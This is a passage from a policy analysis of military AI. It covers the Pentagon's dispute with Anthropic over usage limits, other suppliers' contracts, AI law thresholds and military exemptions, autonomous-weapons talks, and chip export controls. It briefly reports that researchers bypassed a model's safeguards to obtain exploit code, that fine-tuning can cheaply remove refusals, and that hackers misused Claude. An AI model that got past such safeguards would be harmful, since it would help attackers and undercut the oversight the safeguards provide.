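The ruling allows the Pentagon to exclude such products but doesn't require it to. Its practical effect may be that suppliers remove refusals from government versions to avoid a dispute.

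### Who should decide how a model is used?

The government's case starts from democratic control, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. After the April order, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues on more practical grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a model that a mission depends on.

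Anthropic's restrictions could not easily have caused the kind of interruption the Pentagon feared, such as a model refusing during a battle or a commander having to call a company for permission. Either could cost lives. Lin found that the usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Once the Pentagon had deployed a model, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it off. If the contract were breached, the model would keep running and the dispute would come afterwards.

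A trained-in refusal could interrupt an operation, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. These tests are more likely to catch common refusals than rare ones. If a model wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 1,000, a test with 500 independent requests has about a 61% chance of missing the problem. With 3,000 requests, that chance falls to about 5%, so more testing reduces the risk but can't eliminate it.

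Anthropic argues that "lawful" may be too weak a standard when the technology is new. An agency might lawfully buy location records, read public posts and obtain other data on the same people. Before language models, it would have needed thousands of analysts to turn this data into a profile of every adult in a city. Lawmakers who assumed such work was impractical might not have forbidden it.

Amodei also appealed to his technical expertise, telling the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing how it conducts operations. This argument is persuasive for autonomous weapons, because a developer has seen its model fail in ways a buyer may not have tested. It is less persuasive for surveillance, where the main question is how much power a government should have over its citizens. Engineers have no special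 authority on that question, though a company may still refuse to take part in surveillance.

Despite their rhetoric, the two sides partly agree. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help move it to another supplier. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. So even if Anthropic wins its appeal, it cannot make the Pentagon buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

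### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. According to OpenAI, the contract allows all lawful purposes but does not let its system independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every strike, so this clause adds little to existing policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes to them would not loosen the contract's limits.

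OpenAI relies more on technical limits: cloud-only deployment, its own filters and security-cleared staff. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement's safety layer "safety theater", though he had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so his judgment should be treated with some caution. If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes it, the company has more practical control over its deployed models than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. A filter that blocks a request also denies a function at least as clearly as a trained refusal does. The Pentagon therefore seems to have objected less to a supplier's technical control than to a written limit on lawful uses.

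Google's position has moved towards the Pentagon's. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates accepted norms. Some Google employees disagree with the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a group of Google and OpenAI employees filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

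In his January memo, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for operational use on classified networks, and these presumably include the term. Hegseth had already told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and xAI was by then a Pentagon supplier.

Mistral leaves the most decisions to the customer. Its chief executive has said that use is "not our business", which fits its work for Singapore's armed forces, since it could hardly supervise their offline models anyway. He argues that a ministry has more legitimacy than a supplier. This is reasonable for an elected government with working courts, but it would also excuse sales to a government without elections or working courts.

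The licence for Meta's open-weight Llama models forbade military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. In the same month, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said this use was unauthorised, but it could not withdraw the copy.

### What a supplier can check on a classified network

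A condition is more useful if someone can tell when the customer has broken it. The table compares the main kinds.

| Condition | Can the supplier detect a breach? | What else might hold the customer back |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause alone, as with Claude Gov | No | Government lawyers, inspectors, Congress or a whistleblower |
| Trained-in refusal | No | The refusal itself, unless users reword the task |
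| Filter run by the supplier, as OpenAI describes | Partly, for requests that pass through it | Blocked requests and the threat of ending the contract |
| Cloud-only deployment | It can tell where the model runs, but not what happens to the answers | Weapons that lose their data link cannot use the model |
| Licence on open weights | No | The law of the user's own country |

Even a supplier-run filter cannot easily enforce the ban on mass surveillance. A programme to profile a million people might send a million separate requests, each for a summary of one person's travel. Any one of them could come from a legitimate investigation, and the filter may lack information on whether the person is American. The supplier would have to count similar requests over time and know the legal authority behind them.

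The ban on autonomous weapons poses a different problem, because a supplier may be able to see that a model identified a vehicle but not whether an officer reviewed the result or a program fired at once. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions clearly covers a model that suggests targets to people. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support the war in Iran after the talks had collapsed. Claude's part in planning strikes there, including the one at Minab, is disputed, but it would not have broken either restriction if people chose the targets.

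Some of the information needed to detect a breach of the developer's conditions already exists. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. A security-cleared inspector outside the operational chain could review the scores for suspicious patterns. Someone other than the user could then spot a breach without the company being able to interfere in an operation. The inspector would still work for the government, so this check would be weak if senior officials wanted the forbidden use.

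A supplier also needs a remedy once it detects a breach. It can sue or end the contract, but secrecy may make the breach hard to prove. Under NSPM-11, it can't disable or modify a fielded system without federal approval. Its remaining option is to stop providing new models. That hurts the military more as the old models fall behind, but it doesn't stop the use the supplier objected to.

### When a competitor accepts the contract

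A supplier has little bargaining power if a competitor offers a similar model without the same condition. Suppose eight suppliers have equally good models and each has an independent 50% chance of insisting on the condition. The chance that all eight insist is about 0.4%, so the military can almost certainly find one that doesn't. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. They could hold out more easily if they acted together, but the Pentagon could then turn to an open-weight model or build its own.

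A company with a much better model has more power, at least until rivals catch up. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities. The government had already banned Anthropic's products, but White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos. News reports cited by the California court said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. In May Michael described the model as "a separate national security moment". He remained critical of Claude, however. The day after Anthropic's stock-market debut in November, he said the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

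Michael also said that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, but RedState reports that the company allowed weapons development. Michael may have meant the stricter commercial terms that would apply to some contractors, or he may have exaggerated.

Refusing cost Anthropic less than it had feared. The company told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, yet investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public. A small company that sells mainly to the military could not take the same risk. Anthropic's experience shows that a rich company with many other customers can refuse a military contract and survive. But Anthropic's refusal did not make the Pentagon accept its restrictions.

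The refusal may still have had some effect. It made two obscure contract terms a public issue, and OpenAI felt it had to explain how its own agreement dealt with surveillance and autonomous weapons. Congress could go further by writing such limits into law, as the Senate Armed Services Committee's proposal on autonomous weapons would begin to do. The law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, so a competitor couldn't win business by offering looser terms.

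## Which laws and treaties reach these developers and deployments?

Few laws now in force would impose limits like the ones Anthropic wanted. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States apply mostly to large commercial developers and exclude most military uses. The laws of war bind armed forces, but they govern attacks regardless of the software used to plan them. In November 2026 the 128 parties to a weapons convention agreed to work out rules for autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not agree on whether those rules would be binding.

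### Which developers are big enough to regulate

The European Union, California and New York all measure a model's size by the number of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) used to train it. The two states also consider the developer's revenue.

| Law | Training computation | Annual revenue | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 operations | No threshold | Test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft |
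| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the full duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish summaries of risk assessments; report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident |

Illinois's SB 315 also limits its duties to developers above a certain size.

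The EU also has a lower tier. The European Commission generally treats a model that can produce text, images or video as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Its developer must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, though developers of open models are excused from much of the paperwork. California only partly exempts developers with lower revenue. Any developer above the computing threshold must still publish a basic report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. xAI broke only its own promise when it released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025, but California has required such a report for frontier models since January 2026.

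California requires each large developer to write and follow its own safety framework, but doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its framework, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold.

Some capable developers fall below these thresholds. Training computation is commonly estimated as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3, and the agents that CAISI found so easy to hijack ran on a version of R1. Z.ai's revenue in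 2024 was about 312 million yuan ($43 million), far below the $500 million threshold. Training a drone's target-recognition software can take fewer than 10^20 operations, a millionth of the American threshold, so size thresholds would exclude it even if these laws covered weapons.

The best argument for exempting small firms is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If audits, reports and lawyers cost $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 20% for one with $10 million. Rules that only rich companies can afford would protect those companies from competition. The largest models are also the most likely to have dangerous new abilities. A developer can calculate how much computation it will use to train a model before training starts, but can learn what the model can do only by testing it.

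California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the opposite argument in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill aimed at the largest models. He warned that it could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a size threshold but requires much less of developers.

His warning becomes more relevant as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, close to the research group Epoch AI's estimate for language models, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, and a developer could build it without crossing any of these thresholds. The European Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its abilities.

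People who alter published models are harder to cover. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that.

### Why the military is exempt

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

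The word "exclusively" matters for a model with both civil and military customers. A company that sells a language model to hospitals and to a defence ministry must comply with the Act because it has civilian customers, and it must test the model for severe risks if training took more than 10^25 operations. The ministry's use is still exempt, even if it alters the model. If the ministry later lends the system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies again. A ministry that buys a commercial model benefits from tests done for the civilian market, but nobody has to repeat them after the ministry retrains it. A version built only for the ministry would probably be exempt from the Act altogether.

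The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed on the first day. The treaty requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but under Article 3, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." A state may also exempt activities that protect its national security, provided they respect international law and its democratic institutions.

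California's law has a narrower exclusion. Companies must plan for catastrophic risks, but the law's definition of these leaves out risks from lawful activity of the federal government. China's 2023 rules have a similar effect because they apply only to services offered to the public.

The federal government has no comparable law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a responsible committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". No Chinese, European or small developers signed. The accord could still be useful inside the companies that signed, since outside auditors might find faults that a company's own staff missed or played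 down.

### What the laws of war require

The EU's AI Act excludes military AI, and its preamble gives as a reason that public international law is a more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The relevant branch is international humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict regardless of the weapons used.

Three rules of international humanitarian law matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be.

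These rules apply to people and states and concern what an attacker does. They don't mention error rates, test plans or alignment. A commander could use a perfectly aligned model to help carry out a massacre, and the crime would be the commander's order. If a model ignored its instructions but happened to choose only lawful targets, the attack itself might break no rule.

The duty to take precautions creates an indirect need for testing, because a commander who has no idea how often a drone mistakes ambulances for army trucks can hardly claim to have checked its targets. But the law could not easily fix a single standard of accuracy, because the same drone might be lawful on a desert road and unlawful in a town. If a drone attacks 95% of the military vehicles it sees and 1% of the civilian ones, then on a road with 90 military and 10 civilian vehicles it would attack about 86 military vehicles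 and probably no civilian ones. In a town with 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, it would attack about ten of each.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires states to review new weapons to determine whether international law would forbid them in some or all circumstances. A competent reviewer would want test results, but the article doesn't require any particular test or an outside examiner. Governments usually keep their reviews secret. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy.

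Software makes these reviews harder because an update can change a weapon after it has passed. If engineers retrained a drone's targeting model every month, lawyers would need to know which of the twelve versions a year require another review. States tried and failed to agree on this in Geneva in 2026.

Humanitarian law mostly works after harm has been done. The UN-backed finding on the Minab school strike might encourage armed forces to check their data, but it came too late to protect the children at the school.

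### What 128 states agreed on autonomous weapons

States have discussed rules specific to autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 convention restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to A News, the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that many others support.

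In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether it would be a treaty (United Nations, 2025). The experts met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted their report on 4 September 2026. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) described the result as agreement among all 128 parties on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use.

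The experts define a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained this on the last day, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The weapon's purpose or "primary function" is irrelevant, so a manufacturer could not avoid the definition by calling a product defensive. A weapon is autonomous if the people planning the attack name only a category of targets and the weapon chooses within it, but not if they have picked a specific group, such as one formation. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction, which may have helped the American delegation to accept the text.

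The experts also agreed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, that complying with it requires control and human judgment, and that states should reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and keep people accountable. The risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. An army could hardly meet that requirement without testing, so it is the nearest thing in the text to a call for safety work.

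Reaching consensus weakened the text. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December, said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. In den Bosch removed the corresponding paragraph on 3 September. According to an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Armenia had wanted the text to address transfers and weapons that end up with the wrong users.

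Another transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records what delegations said about the finished report a few days later. Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. France listed what was still missing, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, and the technical characteristics of testing and evaluation. By France's account, the states agreed that humans must stay in control but did not agree on how to test whether they can.

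Türkiye accepted the report only on the understanding that it created no new obligations and did not require constant human control or the sharing of source code or training data. It also opposed using the report as a step towards a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the final version "significantly watered down". The agreement still has some value, because states that disagree about almost everything else, including the United States, Russia and China, now share a definition, which they needed before they could begin to draft rules.

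### Two more years, and the word "negotiate"

The parties took up the report at a review conference in Geneva that began on 16 November. Supporters of a treaty wanted a firm mandate. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued jointly with two other organisations, called for one year of negotiations on a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text, and said more than 95 expressed support for a treaty during the conference. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law, had already argued in a working paper (ICRC, August) that the experts' draft was a sufficient basis for binding rules.

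The United States had asked in September for several more years of talks, more meetings each year and subgroups for particular legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law. Russia maintained that existing law is enough and argued that autonomous weapons could make attacks less harmful to civilians. India supported further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

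After five days of talks, the conference gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028, which Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described as a mandate "to elaborate within two years", according to A News. The experts will recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference replaced it, according to Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) overstates what the countries accepted when it reports that they agreed to open formal negotiations.

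Nakamitsu stressed that the path to binding rules was still open. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a significant achievement, but the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. According to ABC Color, Russia, the United States and Israel resisted most, and they mainly objected to a binding instrument.

The American case for more expert work has some merit because the September text leaves hard questions open, such as when a modified weapon needs a new review. Earlier at the September meeting, Austria had said that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the outstanding issues. Austria is probably right about the largest issue, whether the rules should be binding, because that is a political choice that a subgroup of engineers cannot make. Consensus will still be required in 2028, so the three states that resisted binding rules this year will be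 able to do so again.

In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons*, 2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The Red Cross cited the 163 votes when it urged states to negotiate. A similar resolution had 156 supporters in 2025, when Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 42 states had jointly called on the experts to begin negotiating. These votes are not binding, and the five opponents include some of the states whose weapons a treaty would most need to cover.

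### A treaty without the major powers

The General Assembly could start treaty talks without consensus, and campaigners see it as the alternative if the convention fails. States did something similar in the 1990s, when those dissatisfied with the convention's rules on landmines negotiated a complete ban elsewhere. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did.

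A treaty of that kind could still change behaviour by binding the armies that joined, discouraging banks and suppliers from supporting the weapon, and making it embarrassing for other states to use. But such a treaty can weaken if members leave. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine ban because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Members of a treaty banning autonomous drones would face similar pressure, because their enemies might still have them.

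Several governments therefore want to keep the talks where the major powers are. South Africa supports a clear mandate to negotiate, but it warned against moving the issue to another forum, as did South Korea and India. A convention that includes Russia and the United States may not produce any rules, but any it does produce can matter more. Both governments know this, so threatening to negotiate a treaty elsewhere may be the supporters' best way to get a binding protocol in 2028.

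### Pledges on military AI

The United States prefers political commitments. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

The declaration is not binding, but it calls for more safety work than the draft rules on autonomous weapons do. Systems should have well-defined uses and be rigorously tested for them throughout their lives. Operators should be trained to understand a system's limits and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The declaration also calls for senior officials to oversee uses with serious consequences. It covers all military AI, including programs that rank targets. Its weakness is that each government judges its own compliance. The GAO's findings on the Pentagon show how far practice can lag behind such principles,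 even in the country that wrote them.

A separate series of summits, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), began in The Hague in 2023. China supported the first summit's call to action but not the "Blueprint for Action" that about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles. These include human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed the declaration, but the United States and China did not.

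The number of signatories fell as military use of AI grew, partly because the Trump administration has been more sceptical of such commitments than its predecessor. The Dutch defence minister described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while rivals go ahead. Anthropic gave the same reasoning for weakening its pledge to pause.

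In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States and Russia again voted against.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time that the United States and China, the two strongest military powers, had jointly accepted a limit on military AI. The statement is not legally binding and has no means of checking that either side complies. The two governments have since agreed to a wider dialogue on AI.

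The statement covers only the decision to launch. AI could sort warnings of an incoming attack, estimate how reliable they are or suggest a response, and a president would still decide whether to fire. The December 2025 resolution went further, demanding human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including any AI in it. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it.

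The four governments may have objected to outside demands on systems they keep secret, so those votes don't show that they want to let AI launch missiles. American, British and French officials had already promised to keep humans in control of such decisions. But a faulty model could do most harm in the uses that the resolution covers and the statement doesn't, since leaders may have only minutes to judge a warning that software has already filtered.

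### What these rules leave out

SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned that states might be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI. The table compares how the rules apply to five deployments.

| Deployment | Civil AI law | Humanitarian law | CCW text of September 2026 | Voluntary pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer's public chatbot | Yes, in the EU and some American states | No | No | White House accord, if the developer signed |
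| Small developer's open model | Few duties | Only if someone uses it in an armed conflict | No | Usually none |
| Drone that chooses its own targets | No | Yes, including review of the weapon | Yes, but the text is not binding | Political Declaration and REAIM, if the state endorsed them |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer | No | It covers the attack; whether the software needs a weapons review is disputed | No | As for the drone |
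| AI agent that state-linked hackers run in peacetime | It may cover the supplier, but not the hackers | No | No | No specific commitment |

The experts' definition doesn't cover decision-support software, such as a model that only ranks targets, however quickly an officer approves the top-ranked one. This is the most important omission because armed forces already use such software on a large scale. Humanitarian law still requires the officer to check the target, but it doesn't specify how long the check should take or what the software must show.

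States could close part of this gap when they buy such systems. At a March briefing listed by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2026), SIPRI said that procurement is when buyers specify how people will work with a machine, carry out legal reviews and ask for proof that it works. A ministry could do the same for targeting software without waiting for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots argues that good practice is not enough for autonomous weapons and that the law should require every measure to prevent harm.

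The law restricts cyber agents even less. Humanitarian law applies to a cyberattack that forms part of an armed conflict, but most state-linked hacking happens in peacetime, and no treaty bans espionage. Hackers such as those who misused Claude commit crimes under the laws of the countries they attack, but a government that sponsors them won't hand them over. Civil law can instead place duties on the supplier. In the EU, the developer of a large model has to assess whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks and reduce that risk. This may lead to better safeguards on a hosted model, but hackers who run an open model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

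All of these instruments have limited reach because some states have not joined them. China and Russia have not endorsed the Political Declaration, neither the United States nor China joined the 2026 REAIM declaration, and a binding protocol would apply only to states that ratified it. The most detailed obligations for targeting software are in national rules, such as the British rule covering AI across the Ministry of Defence, and a government can change its own rules.

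## Can chips and models be kept from those who skip safety work?

Treaties bind only the states that accept them, but a government can also withhold what a developer needs. The United States has tried to restrict chips, rented computing power, model weights and access to hosted models. Its rules mostly depend on a buyer's nationality and military ties, not on how carefully the buyer tests its systems. Mistral, which has the lowest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, can buy advanced chips more freely than the most careful company in China.

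| Control point | Who controls it | How a rule works | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip designers, factories, makers of chipmaking tools, and the governments that license their exports | The seller needs a licence for certain countries or companies | Smuggling through third countries, front companies, home-made chips |
| Rented computing power | Data-centre operators | The operator checks who owns its customers and needs a licence above a set amount | Intermediaries, hidden ownership, small rentals from many operators |
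| Access to a hosted model | The developer and its cloud partners | The developer blocks some countries or users and filters requests | False accounts, resellers, distillation |
| Model weights | The developer, until it publishes them or someone steals them | The developer needs a licence to send them abroad | Theft; publication ends control altogether |

### Chips and rented computers

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions for licensing some of them. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised remote access. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips remain barred. Legal sales have been small. Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero,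 according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

Chinese companies can instead rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented foreign computers could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

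A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies in China and other countries under an American arms embargo from using advanced chips remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers these chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in those countries or have a parent company there. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer's headquarters are in the United States.

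"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 of them could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about four months. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. So the rule should hinder the largest training runs, but it leaves ample computing power for training smaller models or adapting existing ones.

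The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that are networked to work as one. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. That arrangement would work better for answering users' questions, which splits easily into separate jobs, than for training one large model.

Chip controls depend heavily on whether data centre operators know who their customers are. Exporters must keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks and treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip already installed abroad can also come under the rule if its owner starts renting it to a restricted customer.

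The rule may not survive a court challenge. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had long advised that providing computing capacity is a service, not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had also supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers.

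Smuggling is harder to measure than renting. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, on suspicion of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys export law. Nvidia says the diversion found so far is insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, but it has a commercial interest in that view. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had used Blackwell chips for their latest models. His claim needs confirmation, and even if true, it would not show whether the companies had smuggled the chips or rented them.

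The Entity List can stop sales to a company only after officials add that company to it. Critics faulted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick because his department had not listed Megaspeed. Listing doesn't necessarily stop a developer from releasing new models. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and has released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in that time.

### Checking where a chip is

The proposed Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track where their advanced AI chips are and report suspected diversion. Chipmakers could use inspections, sworn statements from companies, or a signal the chip sends when it connects to a network. In September, Georgetown's CSET concluded that the signal was the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

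Such a check could time the chip's reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Smugglers could delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but not nearer. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there.

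The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account, but on 30 November it announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tool for checking chips' location and identity. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

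A location check would expose a chip that has moved from Malaysia to China, but not one that stays in Malaysia while a Chinese customer uses it. It also could not switch off a smuggled chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter scheme next year, which would require a chip to verify a licence before going online.

By November the Senate had put the Chip Security Act and two related bills into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports. The Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Allied companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan make machines that chip factories need.

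Support for the measures grew after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over reports of a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the allegation. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on 3 December that the head of one advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65%.

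### A released model withdrawn

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to models that customers were already using. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

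Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) argues that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government's worry about foreign intelligence services some factual basis. The government did not publish its letter, so outsiders know the details of the bypass mainly from Anthropic, which wanted the suspension lifted.

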